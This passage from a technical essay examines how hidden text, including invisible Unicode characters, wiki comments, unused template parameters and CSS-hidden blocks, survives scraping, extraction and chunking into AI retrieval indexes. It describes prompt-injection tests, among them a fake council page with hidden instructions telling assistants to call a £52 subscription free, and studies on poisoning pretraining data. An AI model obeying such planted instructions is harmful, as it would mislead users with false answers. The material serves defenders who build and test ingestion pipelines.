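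The AI search assistants of 2023 were affected too. When the researchers gave Bing's chatbot titles with zero-width characters, the sources it cited changed by 18% to 27%, after allowing for changes that happened anyway. For Google's Bard, the range was 23% to 37%. The right-to-left override changed all the sources in both. Microsoft and Google may have fixed the problem since.

Many retrieval pipelines use vector search, which scores chunks by similarity of meaning. An invisible character can affect these scores by changing how the tokenizer splits a word. "Funding" may normally be one token, but with an invisible character in the middle it can become "fun", one or more rare tokens, and "ding", and the model will calculate different numbers from these pieces.

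Boucher and colleagues did not test vector search. Their closest evidence comes from three language models that summarise news. When they inserted many zero-width characters into 500 articles, the summaries shared little wording with summaries of the clean articles. Lighter changes probably affect vector search less, because splitting one word in a chunk of several hundred leaves most of the meaning intact, whereas a keyword search for that exact word fails. A pipeline that combines both methods would have some protection, unless the split word is a rare name on which the whole query depends.

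### Tag characters in a phishing campaign

Microsoft reported in September 2026 that criminals had used tag characters for this kind of word splitting on a large scale. Its researchers had written a detector for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. The detector matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, and high volumes continued on weekdays until mid-May.

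The messages the researchers examined were phishing emails offering business loans, and they contained no hidden instructions. The senders put an invisible tag space inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them. About 96% of the messages the detector matched came from senders with finance-themed web addresses. The trick seems to have helped the criminals little, since other checks, such as the sender's reputation, caught more than 99% of the messages Microsoft's email protection handled.

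Two findings are useful to people who run forums and wikis. First, a tag character doesn't show that someone is attacking an AI system, so moderators should read what the characters spell before judging the author's intent. Second, tag characters are rare in legitimate text. The first version of the detector matched every tag character, so it kept catching legitimate emails that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded these flags, the few remaining matches came mostly from security companies, email providers and researchers. A football forum would have many more of these flags than an inbox, but the same exception would handle them.

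### What normalisation leaves in place

Microsoft advises defenders to normalise text before checking it, by which it means removing or converting invisible characters. Many programmers would take this to mean Unicode normalisation, which instead makes equivalent spellings identical, such as é typed as a single character and é typed as e plus an accent.

NFKC, one of the strongest kinds of normalisation, uses a table to replace many special forms with plain ones. It then puts accents in a standard order and combines letters with their accents where it can. Zero-width characters, tags, variation selectors and bidirectional controls have no entries in the table, so NFKC leaves them in the text.

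To remove them, a program can delete every character that has the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property. The results are very different:

| Original text | After NFKC | After deleting default-ignorable characters |
|---|---|---|
| "funding" with a tag space inside | Unchanged | "funding" |
| Flag of Wales | Unchanged | Plain black flag |
| Woman at a computer | Unchanged | A woman and a laptop |
| *mi-khāham* with its non-joiner | Unchanged | The prefix connects to the next letter |
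| "10²" | "102" | Unchanged |
| Word containing a backspace control | Unchanged | Unchanged |

As the fifth row shows, NFKC can turn 10² into 102. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A related operation, toNFKC_CaseFold, does delete default-ignorable characters, but it also removes the distinction between uppercase and lowercase letters. It is therefore better suited to comparing usernames or preparing an index's private copy of the text than to text that people will read.

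Unicode's Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property covers all variation selectors, almost all formatting characters, and the whole range from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF. That range includes unassigned code points, so a filter based on the property will also catch any characters added there later. Deleting every character in Unicode's "Format" category instead would be a mistake, because it would leave the variation selectors, which belong to a different category, and remove some visible Arabic signs.

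Deleting default-ignorable characters doesn't remove control characters such as backspace, which need their own rule. It also leaves the characters that mark annotations printed beside a text. The Unicode Consortium warns that removing these marks while keeping the annotation can reverse a sentence's meaning. Direction controls are default-ignorable, but deleting a right-to-left override doesn't repair text that someone stored backwards, so a pipeline has to work out the displayed order or set the document aside for a person to check.

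### What blanket removal breaks

Deleting every invisible character from posts would damage ordinary writing. The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales would become identical black flags. Combined emoji would split into separate ones, and letters in Persian words would connect in the wrong places. In several Indian scripts, invisible joiners determine the form a consonant takes and can affect the spelling. Sentences that mix Hebrew and English could appear in the wrong order.

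A company building a search index has more freedom, because it can clean its own copy and leave the post unchanged. Direction controls and most joiners make no difference to a search in English, but the Unicode Consortium advises against blindly removing joiners from text in Indian scripts. Deleting zero width spaces can also cause problems in Thai and Khmer. If a writer used them to mark word breaks, an index that relies on them can no longer separate the words.

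Checking whether each character has a function where it appears would do less damage. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed rules of this kind for Unicode itself. They were responding to outside groups' plans to use variation selectors for invisible data, and they also mention prompt injection. Under their rules, a tag character would be misplaced unless it was part of a valid emoji, and a variation selector would be misplaced if no suitable character came before it. Two identical joiners in a row would nearly always be misplaced too. Programs would display a misplaced character as a missing glyph, so people would see that something was there.

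The Unicode Consortium (2026) said in May that version 18.0 of the standard would clarify the rules for variation selectors. An indexer can apply similar checks without waiting for browsers and fonts to change. It can also be stricter than the proposal, which lets a single selector after an ordinary letter stay invisible in case the consortium later gives that pair a meaning. The indexer can compare each pair of character and selector with the published lists, delete selectors that have no effect, and keep those that Chinese text and emoji need.

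## Wiki pages: source text, templates and database dumps

An indexer can check a forum post for invisible characters, comments and styling without looking at other pages. A wiki article is harder to check because much of what readers see may come from other pages. Wikipedia and thousands of other wikis run on free software called MediaWiki, which builds each article from the wikitext that editors type and from templates, separate pages that hold reusable pieces such as fact boxes and warning notices. An article's source and the page readers see can therefore each contain text that is missing from the other.

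### From wikitext to HTML

To build a page, MediaWiki first runs a preprocessor that removes comments and replaces each template reference with the template's contents, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. A parser then converts the result into HTML. MediaWiki displays disallowed HTML tags as ordinary text and removes disallowed attributes from permitted tags. It caches the finished page so that it doesn't have to repeat this work for every visitor.

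MediaWiki removes comments so early that a word with a comment in the middle still appears whole, and a template with a comment inside its name still loads normally. Both cases are in *comments.txt*, a file of test cases for MediaWiki 1.43. A program that searches wikitext for particular words should therefore remove the comments first and search them separately. As on GitHub, an unclosed comment runs to the end of the page.

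MediaWiki also has a newer parser, Parsoid, which keeps comments. Developers wrote it for VisualEditor, which lets people edit an article much as they would in a word processor. VisualEditor changes the article's HTML and Parsoid converts it back into wikitext, so anything missing from the HTML would vanish from the article. The article on the Bulgarian city of Vidin once lost comments this way. The person who reported the bug on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's bug tracker, objected that comments "often have important messages to other editors". Parsoid now copies comments into its HTML, and VisualEditor shows each one as a small clickable icon.

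According to MediaWiki's *Parsoid/Parser Unification*, readers of the website got HTML from the old parser in early 2023. Parsoid served the editing tools, the mobile apps, the offline reader Kiwix, Google's knowledge graph project and Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for companies that reuse Wikipedia's content in bulk.

Developers have since been moving the website's readers to Parsoid, a few wikis at a time. The travel guide Wikivoyage switched in 2024, and French Wikipedia and four other wikis followed on 25 June 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Parsoid Read Views to deploy ~2026-06-25*). In April 2026, developers began preparing to switch English Wikipedia, but only on its mobile site (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Deploy Parsoid Read Views to MobileFrontEnd readers on enwiki*).

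Comments are less certain to reach the HTML these readers receive, because MediaWiki processes Parsoid's output again before sending it. Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* lists processing steps for section links, tables of contents and language variants. Judging by their names, none of the steps is meant to remove comments, but one with another purpose could still do so. A company that crawls Wikipedia can check by looking for a known comment in a page it has saved.

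### What Wikipedia lets editors hide

Wikipedia's guideline on hidden text treats comments as notes between editors. An editor can use one to hide a disputed passage while others discuss whether it belongs in the article. The guideline discourages comments that advertise a WikiProject (a group of editors who look after a subject) or declare an article perfect and tell people to leave it alone. Some editors would also like to ban keeping rejected material in comments, since the page's history preserves it. Others find it convenient to leave a passage in the source until they have a better reference.

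Wikipedia's accessibility advice tells editors not to strike through statements they think are wrong, because screen readers often ignore strikethrough. It offers commenting the text out as one alternative. Comments on Wikipedia can therefore contain claims that somebody doubted, and an index that kept them as ordinary text would pass those claims to a language model with no sign of the doubt.

Templates once hid text too. If an article left a value in a fact box blank, the template could give that row a CSS class called hiddenStructure. The browser would not display the row, but it was still in the served HTML. On Wikipedia's page on HiddenStructure, Brion Vibber, then MediaWiki's lead developer, warned that this failed in text browsers, in plain-text versions of articles and on any site that copied the articles without Wikipedia's stylesheet. Blind editors objected because their screen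 readers read out the empty rows and sometimes raw wikitext.

Wikipedia disabled the class on 29 December 2006, changing it to put a green outline around the text instead of hiding it. The outline helped editors find the templates that still used the class. MediaWiki's developers later removed the class from the software's standard designs, although *Top priority issues with templates*, from Wikipedia's WikiProject Accessibility, says it may remain in the stylesheets of individual wikis. Template authors now use conditions that the server evaluates, so the unwanted row never reaches the browser. The ban covered only that class, so editors can still hide text with the CSS setting display:none, and an extractor that ignores styles will output it.

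### Transclusion, step by step

Including one page's content in another when someone views it is called transclusion. Suppose a town has its own wiki, with a template for articles about cafés. The page Template:Infobox café contains this wikitext:

```
<div class="infobox">
'''{{{name}}}'''<br>
Hours: {{{hours}}}<br>
{{#if: {{{closed|}}} | Closed {{{closed}}} | Open every day }}
</div>
<noinclude>Copy this box to the top of any article about a café.</noinclude>
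```

The words in triple braces are parameters, blanks that each article fills in. An editor writes an article about the café on Mill Lane and misspells one of them:

```
{{Infobox café
| name   = Mill Lane Café
| hours  = 8 to 4
| clsoed = Mondays
}}
The café opened in 1987. <!-- Year from the owner. Needs a source. -->
```

MediaWiki then does the following:

1. It removes the comment and finds the template's name after the double braces.
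2. It loads the current source of the template and discards the sentence between the noinclude tags.
3. It puts "Mill Lane Café" and "8 to 4" into the matching blanks.
4. It looks for a value named "closed". The article has only "clsoed", so the condition fails and MediaWiki picks the alternative, "Open every day".
5. It puts the finished box into the article and converts everything to HTML.

The editor meant to tell readers that the café closes on Mondays, and the page now tells them that it never closes.

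The text "Open every day" and the label "Hours:" are on the template page, so neither appears in the article's source. Templates on Wikipedia produce a great deal of text this way, including navigation boxes, warnings and converted units of measurement. Anyone who reads only an article's source will miss this text.

The value "Mondays" is in the source but not on the page, because a template ignores any parameter it doesn't use. MediaWiki raises no error when this happens. The ignored value could be a single word or a whole paragraph.

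Conditions also hide text. Here the word "Closed" remains in the template but isn't displayed because the condition failed. Editors can write conditions directly into an article, in which case the text for the unused outcome remains in the article's own source. Readers don't see this text, but dumps include it and patrollers can find it in the source.

The noinclude tags have a counterpart, includeonly. According to Moodle, an educational software project whose documentation covers the same markup, text between includeonly tags appears only where another page transcludes it. A template can use these tags, for instance, to put every café article in a category without adding the template itself. If no other page transcludes an article, the text between its includeonly tags never appears. The related onlyinclude tags limit transclusion to the passage between them.

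### What programs extract from the article

Many programs that process wikitext never run templates. A popular one is mwparserfromhell, a Python library whose strip_code method turns wikitext into plain text. It drops comments and templates by default, but can optionally keep the values of template parameters.

| Text | Article source | Rendered page | Text taken from HTML | strip_code, default | strip_code, keeping parameters |
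|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The café opened in 1987." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "8 to 4" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Open every day" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Mondays" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Comment about the year | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The default setting loses the opening hours. The other setting keeps them but drops the labels, so the box becomes "Mill Lane Café 8 to 4 Mondays". From that text, a model could reasonably generate the answer that the café opens only on Mondays. An infobox should keep its labels in the index, and the simplest way to get them is to extract the text from the HTML after MediaWiki has run the template.

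According to Wikimedia's documentation, Parsoid's HTML stores each template's parameters in an attribute called data-mw so that people can edit them in VisualEditor. In the café article, this attribute would contain "Mondays". A text extractor that ignores attributes would drop the word, but a pipeline that gave a model the raw HTML would include it.

Readers' browsers have received these attributes too. A developer in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate and recommend strategies for ensuring Parsoid HTML payload doesn't degrade performance* found them on German Wiktionary. Together with Parsoid's other additions, they made the entry for "pleasure" about 30% larger than the old parser's version. Another developer put the average increase across pages at 16% before compression. Developers have long planned to store data-mw separately, mainly to make pages smaller.

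Extracted text can also include image captions that readers can't see, because MediaWiki displays captions in only some image layouts. For the "frameless" layout, MediaWiki's *Specs/HTML/2.8.0*, which defines Parsoid's output, puts the caption in an ordinary caption element and relies on a stylesheet rule to hide it. An extractor that ignores stylesheets would output it like any other caption. Readers of the page might still see it as a tooltip.

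### Dumps, page HTML and Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia offers the same articles in several forms, and an AI developer's choice among them determines which hidden text comes along.

| What the developer gets | Comments | Text that templates produce | Unused parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database dump | Yes | No, only the template's name and parameters | Yes |
| HTML from the old parser | No | Yes | No |
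| HTML from Parsoid | Yes, still marked as comments | Yes | Yes, in an attribute |

A database dump is a file containing the wikitext of a whole wiki. It stores templates as separate pages, so a program that builds finished articles from the dump has to transclude them itself. Doing this exactly requires a working copy of MediaWiki, because many infoboxes also run small programs. WikiExtractor, a tool developers often use on the dumps, removes comments and expands templates as well as it can from the definitions in the dump.

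Wikimedia Enterprise's *Where does the HTML come from in the dataset* says that the dataset's HTML comes from Parsoid and suits automatic processing. Customers therefore don't need to expand templates themselves, but they should expect comments and data-mw attributes in the files and decide what to do with both.

MediaWiki's text-extract interface returns plain text or simplified HTML, mainly for short previews. It works from the page after templates have run, but by default it omits tables, including most infoboxes. This removes a lot of clutter, but also facts that readers can see, such as a café's hours.

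Even removing comments from a dump can go wrong. A developer used XWiki, a wiki system that can read MediaWiki's notation, to turn articles from a Wikipedia dump into plain text and found that the comments were still there, for example near the end of the article on anarchism. The only workaround the developer found, described in XWiki's *HTML Comments interpreted as plain text in mediawiki parser*, was to convert each article to HTML, delete the comments with a different program, load the result back into XWiki and then produce the text. An index built from the faulty output would have mixed editors' private notes with the encyclopedia's text.

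A program can also delete too much. PEAR's *Text_Wiki_Parse_Comment* documents a PHP component that removes comments by searching for a pattern, which is set to match the longest possible stretch of text. In an article with two comments, it would delete everything from the start of the first to the end of the second, including the visible text between them. Developers can catch both faults by testing their software with MediaWiki's own test cases, which include comments with extra hyphens, comments inside comments and comments that never end.

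### What patrollers see

Volunteers who patrol recent edits on Wikipedia usually look at a comparison of two revisions, which highlights the changes in the wikitext. In one comparison from the administrators' noticeboard in October 2021, an administrator closes a discussion by adding a template named "atop" and a sentence about the outcome. The comparison shows the template's name and the sentence, but not the box that the template draws on the page.

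New comments and misspelled parameters stand out in this view as much as new sentences do. They are much less conspicuous a week later, because later comparisons show only the lines that changed and a few around them. Someone editing the article may still come across an old comment in the source but hesitate to delete it without knowing why it is there, so comments can stay in articles for years.

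A patroller reading the comparison therefore misses different text than a reader of the rendered page does. The patroller can see "Mondays" but not "Open every day", which every reader and HTML extractor receives. To find it, the patroller would have to preview the page or open the template.

Template edits are harder still to notice. If someone changes "Open every day" to "Closed until further notice" in the template, the box changes in every article that uses that wording. The edit appears in the template's history but not in the articles' histories. An old revision of an article won't show the earlier wording either, because MediaWiki displays it with the current version of each template. The "Related changes" page lists recent edits to the templates an article uses, but patrollers have to think to open it.

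Wikipedia detects some unused parameters automatically. Many infobox templates check the parameter names in an article. If they find an unknown one, such as "clsoed", they warn the editor during a preview and add the article to a tracking category, a list that volunteers use to find and correct mistakes. This list would also expose text that someone had deliberately put in an unknown parameter, but only if the template includes the check and a volunteer reviews the article.

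Edit filters are rules, written by trusted editors, that run before MediaWiki saves an edit. They can log the edit, warn its author or block it. Because filters can apply to the new wikitext, they can match suspicious words in comments and unused parameters as easily as in visible sentences. A filter limited to article edits will miss a harmful change to a template, because the articles themselves haven't been edited.

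### The template vandalism of August 2021

On 16 August 2021, a user who had joined Wikipedia about ten days earlier put a swastika on a red background into a template. About 53,000 pages used the template, including those on Joe Biden and Jennifer Lopez, according to Gizmodo's *Thousands of Wikipedia Pages Vandalized With Giant Swastikas*. Wikipedia restricts who can edit many of its most prominent articles, but one administrator pointed out that the vandal got round those restrictions by editing the template.

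The vandalism did not appear in the articles' edit histories. An Input reporter saw the swastika on Johnny Depp's page at about 9:52 and a normal page a minute later, yet the history listed no changes since 6 August (*Uh, Wikipedia was filled with enormous swastikas this morning*, 2021). The vandal had used Wikipedia's public editing tools, but on a page that few people thought to check. Griffin (2021), in *Wikipedia apparently hacked to display swastikas across different pages*, mistakenly took the missing revisions as a sign that someone had attacked Wikipedia's infrastructure.

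After a vandal edited a template so that an image covered 53,000 pages, volunteers reversed the edit within five minutes and protected the template within fifteen, a Wikimedia spokesperson told The Daily Dot. They could act quickly because readers noticed the image at once. A hidden sentence added to the same template could have entered the HTML of all those pages without prompting any complaints.

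Reversing a template edit does not immediately repair every page. Wikipedia's guideline on high-risk templates explains that MediaWiki updates its stored copies of pages gradually. A page rebuilt during the vandalism may keep the bad version long after the template is restored, and a crawler that visits in the meantime will collect it. Some templates copy their text permanently into each page, so volunteers have to find and correct those pages one at a time.

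By 2022, a bot was protecting templates according to how many pages used them. Unregistered users and the newest accounts could not edit templates used by more than 250 pages. Above 2,500 pages, editors needed an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits, and above 5,000, only administrators and approved template editors could make changes. These rules would have stopped the 2021 vandal from editing that template, but a ten-day-old account with a handful of edits could still have changed a template used by 2,000 pages.

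Other wikis may have no such bot. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki (extension?) to automatically protect or put restrictions in place* (2019), an editor asked for the software to protect heavily used templates so that each wiki wouldn't have to arrange it separately. Even when a template is protected, anyone can usually edit its documentation, which is on a separate page. Noinclude tags keep the documentation out of articles, but a company that indexed every page in a dump would collect it.

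The 2021 vandal wanted people to see the result. Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone hiding instructions to AI systems in a Wikipedia article, whether in a comment, a template or an unused parameter. Perhaps few people have tried, or patrollers have removed the attempts without publicising them. Researchers could check by searching Wikimedia's public dumps of past revisions, which contain most of the comments that editors have since deleted. Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub would be a good model.

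## What scrapers and parsers keep

An AI system can collect a page as wikitext, served HTML, a page rendered in a browser, or a screenshot. The format determines which hidden text the extractor receives, and the extractor's settings determine how much of that text enters the index.

### Source, HTML, browser or picture

Many platforms provide the stored source through an API, an interface for programs. The source contains everything the author typed, including comments and unused link definitions, but not text the platform adds later, such as the output of wiki templates.

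Most crawlers download the served HTML without running the page's scripts, so they miss any text those scripts fetch after the page opens. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that readers' comments were generally in the served HTML. Automatically placed advertisements would not work for planting text, because their main content did not appear in the text extracted from the page.

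A headless browser, which runs without a window, can run a page's scripts before a program collects the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal version of the page. The DOM includes text that scripts have added, but it still contains HTML comments as well as elements hidden with display:none.

Some AI agents operate websites using the accessibility tree, which can omit text that appears on the screen and include text that doesn't. According to the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*, `display:none` removes text from both the screen and the tree, while the attribute `aria-hidden` removes it only from the tree. Other CSS techniques hide text only from the screen, and web designers use them to give extra instructions to people with screen readers.

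A screenshot contains only what the browser drew, though a vision model might make out very faint text that a person would overlook.

The table shows what each form would contain if a platform passed on everything its members typed, including styles.

| What the system collects | HTML comment | Alt text | Collapsed section | Text with display:none | White text on white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
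| Stored source, served HTML or DOM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accessibility tree | No | Yes | Label only | No | Yes |
| Screenshot | No | No | Label only | No | No |

Most systems work from something in the first row, which leaves the extractor to decide what to drop.

### Joining all the text

An HTML parser turns a page into a tree of elements, with the strings of text between the tags as its leaves. The simplest extractors join these strings in order, as get_text did with the café post. Beautiful Soup's manual recommends get_text for getting "the human-readable text", but the command ignores CSS and so cannot distinguish text a human can read from text that CSS hides.

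Developers can make the command include comments by supplying a different list of string types, according to *bs4 package*, the reference for Beautiful Soup's code. Knowing that a company uses Beautiful Soup therefore isn't enough to know whether comments reach its index.

The choice of parser can also affect what get_text returns. Since version 4.9.0, get_text has generally left out the contents of script, style and template elements, which browsers don't display. The manual says this applies with lxml and Python's built-in parser, but doesn't mention a third option, html5lib. If a developer doesn't name a parser, the library picks the best one installed, so the same program could use different parsers on two computers. The manual advises developers to name one.

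Leonard Richardson, who wrote Beautiful Soup, says get_text is "not very reliable, but it is very popular" in *Some tags never contain 'text' per the HTML spec*, the bug report behind the library's change to script and style elements.

### A test with a page about bins

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this kind of extraction. On 15 September 2026, Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed a subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, each in a different place. One told the assistant to say the subscription was free.

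| Where the instruction was | Reached the model? |
|---|---|
| HTML comment | No |
| Alt text of an image | No |
| Block with display:none | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes |
| One-pixel element, also hidden from screen readers | Yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes |

This is expected of an extractor that joins strings and ignores CSS, as get_text does. Saxton reports that hidden text also got through every text extractor in an earlier round of tests, but doesn't name the extractors. The result for the comment and alt text may therefore not hold for a different tool, or for the same tool with other settings.

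The one-pixel element shows how much the format of the collected page matters. It was too small for people to read and absent from the accessibility tree, but it arrived as ordinary text beside the collection days. Saxton's agents reported the four instructions that reached them and acted on none of them.

### Picking out the main text

A scraper that joins every string on a page also collects menus, footers and cookie notices. Many pipelines therefore use an extractor that looks for the main text and discards the rest, which developers call boilerplate.

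Several of these tools score blocks of the page by how much prose they contain. The turbohtml library uses this method, and its manual, *Finding the main content*, explains the first steps. Each paragraph of at least 25 characters adds one point to its container's score, plus another for each comma, because commas are more common in sentences than in menus. The library then selects the container with the highest score.

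This score does not depend on whether the paragraph is visible. A hidden paragraph with four commas would earn five points, just like a visible one, unless the extractor had already removed it. If the paragraph is inside the highest-scoring container, the extractor returns it with the article.

The method suits news articles better than forums. A thread has many short posts and no main block of prose. turbohtml warns that its extractor may return nothing for such a page, or an unexpected part of it. A company indexing a forum may have to write its own rules or fall back on joining all the text.

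#### Trafilatura

Trafilatura, a Python library, combines several methods. By default, its main function works roughly as follows, according to Trafilatura's *Python usage* and the Trafilatura source code:

1. It deletes parts of the page that match a built-in list of patterns, along with images unless the developer has asked for them.
2. It deletes blocks that consist largely of links.
3. It converts the remaining paragraphs, lists, quotations, tables and code into a simpler structure.
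4. It can search the rest of the page for paragraphs, quotations and tables that it missed.
5. If the result is too short, it tries two other extractors, readability and jusText.

Text hidden with display:none survives Trafilatura only if it gets past the first step or a later step brings it back. The other two extractors have their own rules, so a block that Trafilatura drops on a long page could conceivably return on a short one. Developers can skip these extractors with the "fast" setting. The library's html2txt function outputs all the text it can find, and the manual describes it as a last resort.

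Trafilatura's *Core functions* lists the "include_comments" setting as on by default. The setting refers to readers' comments below an article, not HTML comments, so someone who turned it off to remove hidden notes would lose visible discussion instead.

#### Resiliparse

Resiliparse is a fast extractor that developers use on large collections of web pages. Its basic mode skips scripts, stylesheets and a few other elements. Its main_content setting also removes navigation, sidebars and footers, as well as invisible elements "as far as they are possible to detect without rendering the page", according to Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*.

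A program can find display:none if it is written on the element itself, but not if the rule is in a separate stylesheet that the program doesn't apply.

The setting can also remove text that people can see. One of the manual's examples is a heading that contains a link marked aria-hidden. The basic mode outputs "foo Link", while the main_content mode outputs only "foo". The extractor probably treated the link as invisible because of the aria-hidden attribute, although a browser would display it.

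Resiliparse's documentation is inconsistent about alt text. According to the manual, the extractor includes it by default, but the code reference lists the default as off. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.resiliparse*, the reference for a tool that prepares web pages for machine use, turns alt text off explicitly, so the default doesn't apply. Other developers would be wise to set the option explicitly too, on if they want image descriptions and off if they don't, and then test the result on a page with one image.

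#### Readability

Mozilla's Readability is JavaScript code that finds the article on a page. It can run in a browser or, with a library such as jsdom, outside one. Its visibility test looks for the hidden attribute, aria-hidden, and display:none in an element's own style, with an exception that keeps Wikipedia's mathematical formulas. The test does not check colours, and it would miss display:none set in a separate stylesheet.

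The code also uses the names that web designers give to parts of a page. It treats "comment", "replies", "community" and "disqus" (a popular commenting service) as signs that a block is not the article. In a copy of the main code, "hidden" is on a list of names that count against a block. On a user-editable platform, these rules can remove unwanted text, but they can also remove the answers below a question, because those are replies.

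Some extractors check for more kinds of hiding. decruft, a small Rust project, checks for display:none, full transparency and several other settings. It keeps a hidden element if it contains the main text, presumably to avoid deleting whole articles on sites that hide them until their scripts have finished.

### Converting HTML to markdown

AI developers often prefer markdown to plain text because it preserves headings, lists and links in a compact form. Markdown has no notation for colour, size or invisibility, so a sentence in white type becomes ordinary text when the page is converted.

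Markdown's image notation has a place for alt text, so a markdown converter can keep alt text that get_text would drop. Trafilatura, which can output markdown, leaves images out by default. If a developer turns on image extraction, it collects the alt text and title of each image that has a usable address.

An HTML-to-markdown converter cannot restore an unused link definition, because the served HTML does not contain it. The original markdown and the converted version may look alike to a developer but contain different hidden text.

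### Reading text from a browser

A browser has already applied the page's styles, so a program can get the displayed text from it. JavaScript has two similar properties for reading text. MDN's *Node*, from Mozilla's reference site for web developers, explains that textContent returns the text of every element, including scripts and stylesheets. The innerText property takes CSS into account and leaves out hidden elements, but it is slower because the browser may have to recalculate the page's layout first.

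There is an important exception. MDN's *HTMLElement* notes that if the element itself is not on display, innerText returns the same text as textContent. Suppose a page has a paragraph about a café and a block with display:none that contains a note:

| What the program asks for | What it gets |
|---|---|
| textContent of the whole page | Paragraph and note |
| innerText of the whole page | Paragraph |
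| innerText of the hidden block | Note |

A scraper that reads the innerText of each element on a page separately will therefore collect the note when it reaches the hidden block. It will also collect the note if it detaches the block from the page before reading it. Reading innerText once for the whole page leaves the note out.

MDN describes innerText as an approximation of what a person would get by selecting and copying the text. People can select transparent text and white text on a white background, so innerText includes both.

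In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built test pages that hid instructions in eight kinds of places, including comments, image descriptions, page metadata and transparent blocks. Of these, only the transparent blocks should appear in innerText. The researchers opened each page in a browser, saved the full HTML and the visible text, and gave both to the model, so their results can't show how much safer the visible text alone would have been.

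### Tools and channels compared

This table applies to hidden text inside the part of the page that the extractor selects. "Depends" means the outcome varies with a setting, the browser or how the page hides the text.

| Extractor | HTML comment | Alt text | Collapsed section | Text with display:none | White text on white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful Soup, get_text | Depends, off by default | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
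| Resiliparse, basic mode | Dropped | Depends | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Resiliparse, main_content | Dropped | Depends | Kept | Depends | Kept |
| Trafilatura, plain text | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Depends | Kept |
| Trafilatura, markdown with images | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Depends | Kept |
| Readability, text output | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Depends | Kept |
| Browser, textContent | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
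| Browser, innerText of whole page | Dropped | Dropped | Depends | Dropped | Kept |

White text always survives extraction, since none of these tools compares text colour with background colour. Most forums remove contributors' colours before the extractor receives the page, so this matters less there than the table suggests. Platforms do allow collapsed sections, however, and these survive in nearly every row.

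The table omits invisible Unicode characters because page structure does not help find them. Beautiful Soup keeps any invisible characters in the strings it outputs. Trafilatura converts its output to NFC, a milder Unicode normalisation than NFKC, but this conversion does not by itself delete them. Other cleaning steps in a tool may remove some characters and leave others, so a developer should put one from each family in a test page and look for it in the output.

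All of these tools change between versions, so a company could keep a test page with a unique marker word in each channel, run it through the pipeline after every update and check which words appear in the output. Li's study of Office files used the same technique.

### How much user text survives

Graf and colleagues measured how much text from members of the public gets through a real extractor. They studied pretraining data, the web text from which language models first learn, but the early steps are the same as in a retrieval pipeline.

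The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found signs of a commenting system on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live websites. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the output.

These comments were visible, so the figure only measures how often an extractor keeps visible user text. White text inside a user comment might survive about as often as the comment itself, while an HTML comment in the same place should almost never survive.

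Most of the losses came later, from filters that select good training text. Of the pages that still had a planted comment, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules about matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%. The chance that a page from the archive could take a planted comment and carry it all the way into the training data was then:

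0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training collection. The filters passed 7.2% of ordinary comments, slightly more than the share of planted ones they passed, so they did little to separate the two.

A company that indexes one forum for a chatbot would get a different result. Nearly every page on the forum contains user text, so the 3.4% doesn't apply. The company may also have no quality filters, since it needs to answer questions about the forum however well or badly the posts are written. In that case, extraction is the main step that removes text, and it keeps most visible user text.

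Some developers also have a language model rewrite the extracted text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted nonsense and repeated instructions, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. Hidden false claims would presumably survive rewriting just as often once an extractor had turned them into ordinary text.

### From extracted text to chunks

The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, which usually overlap so that a sentence at the end of one stays with the text that follows it. Guo and Wei tested chunks of 256, 512 and 768 tokens, each sharing 128 tokens with the next.

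With the smallest size, a new chunk starts every 128 tokens:

| Chunk | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 256 |
| 2 | 129 to 384 |
| 3 | 257 to 512 |
| 4 | 385 to 640 |

Suppose a long wiki article contains a hidden passage of 20 tokens, at positions 300 to 319. Chunks 2 and 3 both contain the whole passage, so it enters the index twice. If the passage were at positions 375 to 394, only chunk 3 would contain all of it, while chunk 2 would contain the first half and chunk 4 the second.

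For a passage of L tokens, where L is at most 128, and a chunk size of s, the chance of two complete copies is:

(128 − L + 1) / (s − 128)

If consecutive chunks overlap by 128 tokens, a hidden passage of 20 tokens has a 109/128, or 85%, chance of appearing whole in two chunks when each chunk is 256 tokens long. The chance falls to 28% with chunks of 512 tokens and 17% with chunks of 768. These figures assume that the passage is equally likely to start anywhere except near the beginning or end of the page. Most forum posts fit in a single chunk, so the hidden text enters the index once, beside the visible text.

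With a second copy, the passage could take up two of the five results that go into the prompt. But this may not make the model more likely to follow the hidden text. Guo and Wei found that changing the chunk size altered the attack success rate by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The copies matter more when a company cleans up its index, because deleting the chunk that caused a complaint can leave the same passage in the next one.

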